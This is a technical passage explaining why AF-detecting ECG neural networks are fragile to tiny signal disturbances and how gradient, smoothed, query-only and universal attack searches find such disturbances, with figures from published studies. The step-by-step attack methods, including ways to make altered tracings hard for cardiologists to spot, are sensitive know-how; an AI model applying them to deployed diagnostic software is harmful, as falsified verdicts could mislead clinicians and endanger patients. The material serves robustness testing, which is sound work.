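To produce the whole shift of 7.8, a single sample would have to change by 30 millivolts, six times the limit of the recorder used for the 2017 data. If the changes to the samples have random signs, most of their contributions cancel. When all the weights are the same size, the typical shift is ε*m*√*n*, about 55 (√3,000) times smaller than the worst shift. The chance that random signs raise this recording's probability even to 0.5 is less than 1 in 10¹⁶². A tester who tried a million random disturbances would therefore conclude that the network was stable for this recording.

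Goodfellow and colleagues found the same difference between random and directed changes in training. A network that read handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Adding random noise of the same maximum size to the training images left the error rate at 86% to 90%, while training on directed disturbances lowered it to 17.9%. Random noise rarely causes the jump in probability, and an ECG result from Han and colleagues suggests that it rarely reverses one. After they added random noise to their adversarial examples, they could still produce misclassified signals for 87.6% of the recordings.

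The weighted sum is exact only for a linear model. In a network, it holds within one linear piece, where the entries of the gradient act as the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks are close enough to linear for the sum to still work, because designers choose nearly linear units to make training easier. They tested this by calculating the gradient once and moving every pixel by the full cap in whichever direction increased the loss. The error rate of a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. The cap was a quarter of the range from white to black, so the changes were clearly visible, but people could still read the digits.

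*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the assumption of near-linearity. It reports that an image and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces, so the slope between them is not constant, and that the harmful direction contains more changes of slope than a random direction does. Thousands of small contributions can still add up as the slope changes, provided that most of them keep their sign. The sum is then a poor way to calculate the size of the jump, but it still explains why a directed disturbance has a much larger effect than a random one.

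Under the formula, whether a higher sampling rate makes a network more fragile depends on the weights. If a developer doubles the sampling rate and the network spreads the same response over twice as many samples, each weight halves and the shift stays the same. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, used images to test the effect of input size. They shrank the images in three collections to four resolutions and trained 192 networks, each on one resolution. At higher resolutions, a smaller average change per pixel was generally enough to fool the networks. Their slopes evidently did not shrink enough to compensate for the extra pixels.

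Some theories hold that such fragility is unavoidable in high-dimensional spaces. If each class spreads smoothly through the space, nearly every point lies close to a boundary, whatever the classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes instead occupy a tiny fraction of the space, and that this fraction shrinks rapidly as the resolution rises. With their measured values, the theoretical lower limit on the chance of an adversarial example fell below zero, so it was uninformative. They leave open whether the trend comes from the data and the geometry together or from the design of the networks. Larger images also contain more fine detail, which gives a network more faint patterns to learn from. This explanation is separate from the one that larger inputs add more terms to a sum.

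The clearest hint for AF networks comes from the shape of Han and colleagues' disturbances. They averaged each disturbance over windows of 5 to 19 samples, or 17 to 63 milliseconds, so neighbouring samples moved largely together. If the network's slopes had alternated in sign from one sample to the next, this averaging would have cancelled most of the effect. The disturbances still changed most of the network's correct answers, so its slopes must often have kept the same sign for about as long as part of a P wave.

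### Patterns that no cardiologist uses

Accumulation explains how small changes can produce a large effect, but not why training gives the network weights that respond to them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute this to real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. Let *y* be +1 for AF and −1 otherwise. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed disturbance:

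$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature helps to predict the label, but a small disturbance can erase or add it. As an invented example, suppose people with AF, who tend to be older, hold the electrodes less steadily, and this leaves a 5-microvolt ripple on many of their recordings. The ripple would help to predict AF, though no cardiologist would look for it. A disturbance of 10 microvolts could erase it or add it to a normal recording. Training rewards only correct labels, so it doesn't favor P waves over the ripple.

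Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building a set of training images whose labels looked wrong to people. For example, they altered a picture of a cat slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a dog, then labelled it "dog". They trained a new network on thousands of such pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the new network was right 63.3% of the time when they had chosen the wrong labels at random. A network trained on the normal data scored 95.3%, and guessing would score 10%.

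Some of the 63.3% could come from visible features that the alterations had shifted slightly towards the new label. In a stricter version, the wrong label followed a fixed rule, such as "dog" for every cat, so that relying on visible features would lead to the wrong class. The new network still scored 43.7%. It can only have learned to do so from the faint alterations, so those must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of the class.

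The theory predicts that a disturbance made for one network will often fool another trained separately, because both learn the same faint patterns. It also predicts that removing those patterns from the training data will make an ordinary network steadier. Ilyas and colleagues report evidence for both, but acknowledge in a footnote that adversarial examples may also have other causes.

Others dispute what the faint patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if the patterns were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, and questions whether it can. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The equivalent in an ECG might be the last few milliseconds of a P wave. A network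 could then use the same waves as a cardiologist and still be fragile, because it depends on a small part of the wave that a few microvolts can change.

Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, attribute fragility to patterns outside the P, QRS and T waves. They studied diagnosis in general, rather than AF alone, using PTB-XL, a public collection of twelve-lead ECGs. They measured performance with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Smooth disturbances lowered an ordinary network's F1 from 0.796 to 0.532. Their own method, which separates the heartbeat waves from the background, scored 0.632 under the same attack.

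However, their test of the separate components weakens that explanation. A version that only added a mask marking the heartbeat waves scored 0.533 under attack, almost the same as the ordinary network. If the background were the main cause, the mask alone should have helped, so this result fits better with the view that the fragile patterns lie within the waves themselves. The full method also trains the network to give similar internal values for original and attacked recordings, which could account for some of the gain.

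In *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, Wiedeman and Wang (2024) consider non-robust features the most unifying explanation. They reasoned that networks with different features should not all fail on the same disturbance. Using the 2017 AF recordings, they trained groups of networks with a penalty for similar internal features. Under the stronger attacks, these groups performed better than groups trained in the ordinary way. In another version, each network received only part of the signal's frequency range. This did not improve accuracy, but it made the group's uncertainty a better indicator of its errors. These results suggest that shared features cause some of the shared failures, but Wiedeman and Wang did not identify a pattern in the ECG and show that the disturbances acted through it.

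Such a demonstration would matter because it is now widely repeated that classifiers often rely on features other than those cardiologists prioritise. *ECGGuard* (2026), which hides identifying marks in ECG signals, cites earlier work for this claim and concludes that a mark too faint to see could still alter a diagnosis. That is a good reason to test the marks. The Ilyas relabelling experiment could establish the claim for AF, but its published results are for images.

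Han and colleagues suggest that people are steadier because they use coarser features, such as the R-R interval and the shape of the P wave, but they did not test this. The explanation is convincing for the R-R interval, because a 10-microvolt disturbance is a hundredth of the height of a 1-millivolt R peak and can hardly move the peak in time. It is less convincing for the P wave, which can be barely larger than the noise. The experts who relabelled the most contentious 2017 recordings often disagreed with each other, so human readers also become unreliable when the decisive evidence is faint.

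### Too few recordings near the boundary

Another explanation is that the training data do not determine how sharply the probability should change. The outputs of the steep and gentle toy networks in the previous section differ only where *d* is between −0.2 and 0.3. If no training example falls inside that range, both networks fit the training data equally well.

Few of the 758 AF recordings in the 2017 collection will lie close to any particular part of the boundary between AF and other irregular rhythms. The shortage is easy to count in a linear model, which has one weight for each of the 9,000 samples in a recording. The 8,528 training recordings impose at most 8,528 conditions on those weights, so there are at least 472 independent ways to change the weights without altering the log-odds of any training recording.

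Ordinary training never corrects the part of such a model's starting weights that lies in these directions. This leftover part depends on the random seed and does no harm on the training recordings, but it can let a disturbance change the output. Jia and Liao prove a similar result for a simplified linear layer, in which weights that do not affect the training objective keep their random starting values unless the developer adds a penalty on large weights. The count of 472 does not apply to a convolutional network, which uses the same filters all along the recording, but such a network must still return an output for countless inputs that resemble no training recording.

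If this explanation is right, instability should be worst for rare classes and should decrease as a developer adds data near the boundary. *ECGGuard* states, citing earlier work, that rare rhythm classes are particularly sensitive. A developer of regulated cardiac software that detects AF reports that performance clearly improved after labelling a fairly small number of extra recordings whose scores were uncertain, for example between 0.1 and 0.9. He meant performance on ordinary recordings, which can improve without the network becoming more stable. Han and colleagues left open the effect of the size and composition of the training data.

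A shortage of training data can't be the whole explanation. The digit collection that Goodfellow and colleagues used has far more training images (60,000) than pixels per image (784), and their networks still failed on most disturbed digits. Wiedeman and Wang also point out that networks that do well on new data often fail on slightly altered copies of their own training examples, even though they were trained on the correct label for an almost identical input. A million more AF recordings would probably help with unusual rhythms, but the image results give little reason to expect that they would remove the sensitive regions.

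### Input scaling and overconfident outputs

The units of the signal can also affect the network's sensitivity. Developers usually standardise a recording by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the voltages vary. If the standard deviation is 200 microvolts, a 10-microvolt disturbance becomes a change of 0.05. A network that reads raw microvolts receives a change of 10. The random starting weights are usually the same size in both cases, so the network that reads raw microvolts begins training with a slope 200 times as steep per microvolt. Training may reduce the slope, and many designs rescale the values again between layers, so the difference can shrink or disappear.

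The same developer's team discovered by accident that skipping standardisation sometimes gave noticeably better results on certain kinds of input, which he found plausible for signals with low R waves. But he warns that a model without standardisation is likely to be "highly opinionated", with tiny changes in the signal causing large swings in its output. The warning sign he gives is a best decision threshold of 0.0000023 (log-odds of about −13). This is one practitioner's account, and he gives no measurements of the swings and no comparison with an otherwise identical standardised model.

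With a threshold that low, the verdict can also change when the probability barely does. A recording's probability could rise from 0.000001 to 0.000004 and change the verdict from "not AF" to "AF", although the recording's sensitivity *S* is practically zero. For the probability to rise from the threshold to 0.99, the log-odds would have to increase by more than 17. Large swings between 0 and 1 in such a model therefore require very large changes in the log-odds.

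Standardising each recording separately has the side effect of amplifying quiet recordings, including any disturbance in them. A 10-microvolt disturbance changes the network's input by 0.05 if the recording's standard deviation is 200 microvolts, but by 0.2 if it is 50 microvolts. The effect on the input can therefore differ fourfold between two recordings with the same rhythm.

Overconfidence acts at the network's output, where it exaggerates the log-odds. Suppose a disturbance moves the log-odds from −1 to 1, which raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.73. If all the log-odds are multiplied by 4, the same disturbance moves the probability from 0.018 to 0.982. Every verdict at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same, but *S* for this disturbance more than doubles, from 0.46 to 0.96. Training encourages this scaling because, even after a network classifies all its training recordings correctly,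 moving their scores further from 0.5 still reduces the penalty that training minimises. Overconfidence therefore explains why the jump is so large, but not why a small disturbance crosses the boundary.

Networks can also assign a high probability to a class when the input resembles nothing in the training data. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started with images of random noise and adjusted each one until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. For a standard network, they estimated that these images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, those whose adjusted images varied in fewer directions resisted attacks better.

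The starting noise already varied in every direction, so the figure of 3,060 mainly shows that almost any image has another close to it that the network will classify with high confidence. This agrees with the high-confidence errors Han and colleagues found in their AF network. An AF network trained on the 2017 data has a class for noisy recordings, but its 279 examples cover only a few of the ways a signal can be meaningless.

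### Shared patterns and individual quirks

These explanations are compatible, and recent experiments have begun to measure how much each contributes. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that the main cause may be superposition, the sharing of units between features. Features that share units interfere with each other, so small changes in many unrelated features could together push up the one that indicates AF. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed how well the model resisted disturbances, and changing its resistance changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they report only that training for resistance changed the superposition, so their evidence that superposition causes fragility comes from the toy models.

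In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separated disturbances that use real patterns in the data from those that exploit a quirk of one trained network. They trained four more copies of an image network from different random seeds. For each disturbance that fooled the original, they measured how far it moved the copies' average output, relative to the usual difference between images of the two classes. A disturbance that hardly moves the copies' output probably exploits a quirk of the original network.

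The answer depended on the size of the disturbance. At a cap of 1/255 of the pixel range, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image, 64% of the successful disturbances moved the copies by less than a tenth of the usual difference. That share fell to 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiment with disturbances designed not to affect the copies. A network trained on those images with random labels scored 11.3%, close to guessing, compared with 62.0% for ordinary disturbances, so the quirks contained almost nothing that a new network could learn from.

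They also found that a training method designed to avoid sharp changes removed many of the quirks but did not change the average disturbance needed to manipulate the real patterns. This is good evidence that image networks have two separate weaknesses. On this evidence, non-robust features account for most failures at larger caps, while poorly determined weights could produce many of the failures at the smallest ones.

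If AF networks behave the same way, many of the corner cases that a tester finds at 2 microvolts will disappear when the developer retrains from another seed, and new ones will appear. More of the cases found at 50 microvolts should remain. A developer could check this on the 2017 data by training the same network from five different seeds and trying each disturbance that succeeds on one copy on the other four.

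The result would need careful interpretation, because the method assumes that copies of a design learn nearly the same boundaries, and Crawford and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail when training runs vary a lot. Irregular beat timing even had opposite effects in some of Jennah and colleagues' five AF networks. A disturbance that causes an error in only one copy might therefore act through a real feature of AF that the other copies use differently.

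## How does a gradient search find the worst small change to a recording?

Most of the disturbances in these experiments came from a gradient search, which holds the network's weights fixed and adjusts the samples of one recording to push the output up or down. The search relies on backpropagation, which training also uses to adjust the weights until the outputs match the labels. Backpropagation starts at the output and works back through the layers, multiplying the slopes along the way. One backward pass gives the output's slope with respect to each of the 9,000 samples in a 30-second recording and takes about as long as running the network once or twice. Someone without the weights could estimate each slope by raising and lowering one sample at a time, but that would take 18,000 runs.

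### The steps of the search

Let *z*(*x*) be the log-odds of AF for the recording *x*, and let ε be the largest change allowed at any sample. The simplest search, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x z(x)\big).$$

The symbol ∇ₓ*z* stands for the gradient, and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1, −1 or 0. Every sample with a nonzero slope therefore moves by the full cap in whichever direction raises the log-odds. That is the worst disturbance for a plain weighted sum, but in a network the slopes change along the way, so a direction that was right at the start may be wrong halfway. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

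$$x^{(k+1)}=\operatorname{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x z(x^{(k)})\big)\Big).$$

The clip operation keeps every sample within ε of its original value. If a sample started at 120 microvolts and the cap is 10, any value above 130 goes back to 130. Wiedeman and Wang call PGD the most common search under this kind of cap. For one recording, it runs as follows:

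1. Run the network on the original recording and note the AF probability.
2. Start from the recording itself, or from a copy with a random change within the cap at every sample.
3. Compute the gradient of the log-odds.
4. Move every sample by α in the direction of its slope.
5. Clip the samples that have moved too far.
6. Run the network on the result, and save it if its AF probability is the highest so far.
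7. Repeat steps 3 to 6, for example 20 times, then go back to step 2 with a new random change.

To look for a fall in the probability, the tester subtracts the steps instead of adding them and saves the lowest value. A probability that is originally 0.02 can't fall by more than 0.02, so only the upward search matters, but both searches are needed when it is originally 0.5. The largest change found is a lower bound on the sensitivity *S*. With 20 steps and five starts, searching in one direction takes 100 gradient calculations per recording.

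Most published searches increase the training loss for the correct label instead of the AF log-odds. With two classes, the search direction is the same either way. With the four classes of the 2017 data, increasing the loss can push a normal recording towards "other rhythm" or "too noisy" and leave its AF probability almost unchanged. A tester who wants to know *S* for AF should use the gradient of the AF log-odds.

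### Log-odds or probability

The slope of the probability is the slope of the log-odds multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*):

$$\nabla_x\,p = p\,(1-p)\,\nabla_x z.$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, about 0.01 at 0.99 and 0.0001 at 0.9999. If a search takes steps proportional to the slope, its first step would therefore be 2,500 times smaller at 0.9999 than at 0.5. The sign methods avoid this problem in principle, because multiplying every slope by the same positive number leaves their signs unchanged.

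That argument fails when the computer rounds the probability. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, a computer stores the probability as exactly 1 once the log-odds exceed about 17. Then 1 − *p* is exactly 0, every slope of the probability is 0, and the search stays where it started. Very small probabilities don't round to 0 until the log-odds are much more extreme, so the problem first affects recordings that the network classifies as AF with near certainty. Taking the log-odds directly from the last layer, before the network converts them to a probability, avoids the problem. Recalculating them from the rounded probability would give infinity.

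*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrates the effect on an image classifier that seemed to resist disturbances. Almost every entry of the gradient of its training loss was zero, and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Dividing all the class scores by a constant restored the gradient, and the same search then caused far more errors. The division cannot change which class scores highest, so the classifier was just as fragile before it. An overconfident AF network could also appear stable in a test because its gradient is mostly zero.

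### How a search fails on an unstable network

A gradient search can also fail if it starts where the gradient is zero. In the steep toy network from earlier, the gradient is zero at *r* = 0.50 and *q* = 0.51, so a search from that point never moves and misses the nearby jump in probability. A random start that changes each input by up to 0.05 lands on the slope 40% of the time, and following the gradient from there reaches a probability of 0.961. With five random starts, at least one succeeds 93% of the time.

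Random starts help less with a real recording. The effects of random changes to thousands of samples mostly cancel, so the search rarely starts much further up the slope. A random start does switch some of the network's units on or off, which gives the search different slopes to follow.

The size of each step also affects the search. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss stops rising after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and such small steps gave no better final results. A search of 1,000 steps is therefore not necessarily more thorough than one of 50. Their version of the search, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the cap. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

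They also replaced the training loss with a measure that does not depend on how confident the network is. The measure is the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. It requires at least three classes, so it works for the 2017 data but not for a network that only separates AF from everything else.

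Croce and Hein built AutoAttack by combining two versions of Auto-PGD with two unrelated searches, one of which uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 image classifiers from 35 papers that had claimed some resistance to disturbances. In all but two cases it found more errors than the original paper had, and for 13 classifiers the accuracy under attack was more than 10 percentage points lower than reported. The classifiers' developers had good reason to measure stability carefully and still missed errors, so a single PGD run with default settings is weak evidence that an AF network is stable.

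### The first search on AF recordings

When Han and colleagues applied PGD to their 13-layer network, the disturbed tracings looked wrong. PGD moves every sample by the same amount at each step, and most samples end up at one limit or the other, so the disturbance becomes a square wave that jumps between +10 and −10 units (microvolts, if the network reads the files unscaled). The jump is only 0.2 millimetres high on ECG paper, but the two specialists who saw 100 pairs of original and altered tracings picked out the altered one 95% of the time on average. Whether a disturbance is visible evidently depends on its shape as well as on the cap on each sample.

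Han and colleagues therefore searched over smooth disturbances. They let the search adjust a hidden list of values θ, one per sample, and added only a smoothed version of it to the recording:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\theta * K_i,\qquad K_i[m]\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right).$$

The star stands for a moving weighted average, and each *K* is a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped set of weights that sum to 1. The five kernels cover 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 samples, with σ equal to 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. Because an average cannot exceed its largest input, keeping θ within 10 units also keeps the disturbance within 10 units. With these kernels, neighbouring samples of the disturbance can differ by at most 3.3 units, compared with 20 for the square wave.

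The search began with 20 steps of ordinary PGD, each of 1 unit, and used the result as the starting value of θ. It then took 40 more steps on θ. Because the smoothing was inside the search, the gradient for each entry of θ included the effect of neighbouring samples, and the search was for the best smooth disturbance. Smoothing a finished PGD disturbance would have been simpler, but it would have averaged away some of the changes that mattered.

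This search produced the 74% success rate, which corresponds to roughly 550 recordings. Smoothing also lowered the specialists' score for picking out the altered tracing from 95% to 62%. The heart-rhythm specialist scored 65% and the other reader 59%. Someone guessing would score 59% or higher about 4% of the time. These figures come from the 2019 preprint of the study, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2020.

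The 74% counts recordings whose verdict changed, not recordings with a large *S* for AF. For normal, other and noisy recordings, Han and colleagues counted any change of verdict, so a normal strip that became "other rhythm" counted even if its AF probability hardly moved. For AF recordings, they searched only for a change to normal. They also used one starting point per recording, and more starts might have raised the figure. In late 2025, Jia and Liao still described these smooth disturbances as a severe threat to ECG networks.

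### From one disturbance to a region

A search returns one altered recording, but a tester also wants to know whether nearby recordings behave the same way. The altered recording is itself a corner case, because reversing the change restores the original probability. The same is true of every other high-scoring recording that differs from the original by no more than the cap.

Han and colleagues used three methods to collect such neighbours for one example. First, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 5 units to the disturbance and smoothed the sum, which gave the thousand noisy copies described earlier. Second, they joined the left half of one copy to the right half of another where the two crossed. Third, they found the lowest and highest values that the thousand copies reached at each moment, then made another thousand copies by drawing random values between these limits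 and smoothing the result. The network misclassified every recording from all three methods.

This is good evidence for a region, but the samples came from a smaller part of it than they appear to. The smoothing kernels shrink independent noise to about 30% of its size, so noise of 5 units reached the network as noise of about 1.5. The draws from the band shrink in the same way and fall mostly near its middle. More importantly, the noise was random, so the network could classify all thousand copies as AF even if a directed change of 1 or 2 microvolts would return the classification to normal. The experiment shows that the region is wide in most directions, but it doesn't measure the narrowest width. A gradient search that starts from the altered recording and lowers the AF log-odds would measure that width better.

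Han and colleagues' figure of 87.6% for noisy copies across the whole test set is harder to interpret, because they do not make clear whether the network had to misclassify every noisy copy for a case to count, or only one. In the remaining 12.4%, the disturbance probably moved the recording only just across the boundary, so noise or a second smoothing moved it back.

### Measuring distance the way a reader does

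Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *ECGadv*, turned the problem round. Instead of fixing a cap and looking for the largest effect, they chose the verdict they wanted and looked for the least noticeable change that would produce it. The search minimises

$$D(x,x_{\text{adv}})+c\cdot\max\Big(0,\ \max_{i\neq t}s_i(x_{\text{adv}})-s_t(x_{\text{adv}})\Big),$$

where *s* are the network's class scores before they become probabilities, *t* is the chosen class, *c* is a weight and *D* measures how noticeable the change is. The second term falls to zero as soon as the chosen class has the highest score, and after that the search only reduces *D*.

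The difficulty is to choose *D*. The usual measure in image research is the total energy of the change. Chen and colleagues point out that people see an ECG as a line and judge its overall shape, so a small jagged change stands out more than a larger gentle one. Dynamic time warping, which compares two curves after stretching one to fit the other, matches human judgement better, but even a version suited to gradient search took 12.28 seconds per step, compared with 0.05 for total energy. They settled on a measure of smoothness that is just as quick:

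$$D_{\text{smooth}}=\operatorname{var}(\delta_i-\delta_{i-1}).$$

This measure is the variance of the jumps from one sample of the disturbance to the next. It is zero whenever all the jumps are equal, so it is zero for a steady upward drift, although the researchers say that it is zero only for a constant disturbance. Slow changes generally add little to the measure, however large they become. The researchers also tested a version that adds a small penalty for total energy.

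They attacked a public reimplementation of the 34-layer network by Rajpurkar and colleagues, trained on the 2017 data, using up to 360 correctly classified recordings from each class. The search for the smallest total energy changed the classification from AF to normal in 97.2% of attempts and from normal to AF in every attempt. The search using the smoothness measure succeeded in 99.9% of attempts across all twelve pairs of classes. These rates can't be compared with Han's 74%, because this search can enlarge the disturbance without limit until the classification changes. The useful result is how small a disturbance was enough for each recording, which the success rate doesn't measure.

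The checks with human readers are more informative. Fifty-seven people without medical training compared the smoothness and total-energy versions, and judged the smoothness version closer to the original in 81% of comparisons. Three cardiologists then classified twelve original strips and three altered versions of each, one at a time and in random order. All three gave every altered strip the same class as its original. They weren't told which strips belonged together, which made this a stricter test than Han's comparison of pairs. But only three of the twelve originals showed AF. The researchers suggest that the cardiologists relied on the spacing of the peaks, while most of the changes lay in the valleys between them. If so, the result is weaker evidence about strips on which the diagnosis depends on a faint P wave.

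### Searching without the weights

A hospital that buys AF software usually can't see the weights, and some programs report only a verdict. In *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models*, Nemoto, Rajapaksha and Perouli (2022) tested what a search can do with verdicts alone. They rebuilt a network by Hannun and colleagues, trained it on the 2017 data to an accuracy of about 91%, and applied the HopSkipJump method.

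The method starts from a second real recording that has a different verdict. It blends the two recordings and repeatedly halves the range of proportions in which the verdict changes, until it is close to the boundary between the verdicts. There it tries many small random changes, initially 100, and records which ones keep the second recording's verdict. It then averages the changes, giving positive weight to those that keep this verdict and negative weight to those that lose it, to estimate the direction that leads away from the boundary. The search steps in that direction, then blends back towards the original recording to find a closer point on the boundary. Each round brings the altered recording nearer to the original while keeping the wrong verdict.

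Nemoto and colleagues stopped the search after a fixed number of queries, that is, runs of the network. The table gives the remaining distance to the original, measured as total energy:

| Query limit | Recordings | Median distance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88 | 42.8 | 6.4 |
| 5,000 | 97 | 40.0 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 24.0 | 3.8 |
| 15,000 | 92 | 19.7 | 1.7 |

The paper gives no unit for these distances, but they are almost certainly not in microvolts. A distance of 42.8 microvolts spread over 9,000 samples is less than half a microvolt per sample, which would be invisible, yet the researchers describe visible changes in the median cases at the two lower limits. The distances probably refer to standardised recordings. If the standard deviation is 200 microvolts, the median after 15,000 queries corresponds to about 40 microvolts per sample, and the smallest distance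 to about 4. Han's cap of 10 microvolts per sample would then allow a distance of at most 4.7. A typical result of this search would therefore be about four times as large as the largest change Han and colleagues allowed, and only the smallest few would be comparable.

Those best cases are also less relevant to AF, because the closest pair went from "too noisy" to normal. The median example at 10,000 queries was a normal strip that the network classified as AF after the change, and a reader could notice the added noise by comparing it side by side with the original. No cardiologist examined the strips. For a developer who has the weights, a gradient search takes less computation and is more effective. The verdict-only search is still useful as a cross-check, because it works even when zero slopes or rounding would block a gradient search.

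### One disturbance for every patient

The searches so far fit a disturbance to one recording. A universal disturbance is a single change that alters the network's classification of many recordings, and finding one would point to a weakness in the network as a whole. To search for one, a tester adds up the gradients from many recordings before each step. Using gradients of the log-odds instead of the probability matters more here, because recordings with probabilities near 0 or 1 would contribute almost nothing to a sum of probability gradients.

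Chen and colleagues made disturbances that still work when they start at an unpredictable moment. At each step, they shifted the disturbance by several random amounts and followed the average gradient. They also removed the frequencies that ECG devices filter out, which are those below 0.05 hertz and the 50 or 60 hertz of mains electricity. To test the method, they took ten disturbances for each pair of classes, each made from one recording, and added them to 100 other recordings of the same class at 200 random shifts. Average success rates ranged from 97% to 100%, and the rate for turning a normal rhythm into AF rounded to 100%.

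These rates are surprisingly high, but the search set a minimum size for the disturbance, as well as a maximum, so that it would carry over to other recordings. The paper gives neither limit in microvolts, and the cardiologists saw only the disturbances made for individual recordings, so we don't know whether a reader would still recognise a normal rhythm with one of these added. When the researchers confined the disturbance to a shorter stretch, down to 5 seconds, success usually fell sharply. It fell more slowly when the target was AF, perhaps because the network had learned to label a whole strip AF if any part of it shows AF.

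A later study suggests that size was essential. Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, report that a universal disturbance limited to 10 microvolts does not work well on ECGs, because the waveforms of different patients vary too much. They raised the limit to 100 microvolts in the limb leads and the first chest lead, and to 200 in the other chest leads. Their search looks for the one disturbance *v* with the highest average loss over all recordings,

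$$\max_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x+v),\,y)\big],$$

and smooths the gradient before each step, with a filter that removes frequencies above 15 hertz and an average over 50 milliseconds. For comparison, they built a universal disturbance with an older method and smoothed it only at the end.

On the PTB-XL collection, Jia and Liao's disturbance changed the classification of the network it was made for in 82% of recordings, slightly more than the comparison method's 80%. On a network of another design, it succeeded in 58% of recordings, while the comparison method succeeded in 17%. On a third design, the comparison method did better, with 35% against 31%. On two other ECG collections, the disturbance succeeded in 29% and 35% of recordings. Building the smoothing into the search helped the disturbance carry over to one of the two other designs, so the evidence for the general advantage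 they claim comes mainly from a single network.

The disturbance is not a corner case of the AF kind, because in 90% of the successful cases the network reported a heart attack. Jia and Liao say that the disturbance imitates the raised ST segment (the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave) by which doctors recognise a heart attack, so a cardiologist who saw that tracing might agree with the network. It is unclear how one fixed wave could raise the ST segment in every patient, since heartbeats fall at different times in different recordings and the paper describes no step that aligns them. Jia and Liao add that lowering the filter limit to 5 hertz makes the disturbance invisible, but they give no success rate for that version. No one has yet demonstrated a single disturbance of a few microvolts that raises the AF probability in most patients.

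### Compressed and pretrained networks

Watches and handheld recorders often run a compressed copy of a network, with some weights removed or all of them rounded, but the developer may search the full version. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) examined how well disturbances found on one version also work on the other. The networks used brain signals (the electroencephalogram, or EEG) from nine people to identify which of four movements a person was imagining. The search was PGD with 20 steps and five random starts.

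With changes to the standardised signal capped at 0.005, the accuracy of EEGNet, a compact network, at classifying imagined movements fell from 57.4% to 22.8%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. For an ECG with a standard deviation of 200 microvolts, the same cap would be 1 microvolt. Another network, ShallowConvNet, started at almost the same accuracy but fell only to 42.4%, so the network's design makes a large difference. These figures are a poor guide to how fragile an AF network would be at 1 microvolt, because imagined movements are much harder to classify than AF, and a network that is wrong 43% of the time probably already has many recordings near a boundary.

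Their checks on the search apply more widely. In a pilot test, searches of 10, 20 and 50 steps led to the same average accuracy. The single-step method was nearly as strong as PGD. Accuracy under the two methods differed by 0.06 percentage points at a cap of 0.001 and by 0.93 points at 0.01. The slopes must therefore have stayed nearly constant within these small caps, as Goodfellow and colleagues assumed, though the growing gap suggests that the assumption becomes less accurate as the cap increases.

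Rounding the weights and intermediate values to 8 bits barely changed which disturbances worked. On the rounded copy of EEGNet, disturbances made for the full network caused 99.4% of the drop in accuracy that the copy's own disturbances caused. A figure above 100% would have meant that misleading slopes had made the search on the copy fail. Removing half the weights lowered the figure to 96.3% for EEGNet and 89.7% for ShallowConvNet. The pruned copies were as fragile as the originals, but to slightly different disturbances, so a developer should repeat the search on the version that goes into the device.

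A network that is already inaccurate can lose little accuracy under attack without being stable. The copy of EEGNet with 70% of its weights removed scored 26.0% on undisturbed signals and 24.0% under attack, but it was practically guessing even before the attack.

Published gradient searches on large pretrained ECG models are hard to find. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (2025) compares eight such models, including HuBERT-ECG, which has 97.2 million weights and was trained on 9.1 million samples.

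*Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026) says that earlier comparisons of these models focused on how well they perform their final tasks. It adds an analysis of the models' internal representations, which is different from searching for disturbances. Pretraining on millions of recordings might reduce the number of sensitive regions or only move them, and we can't tell which from accuracy scores.

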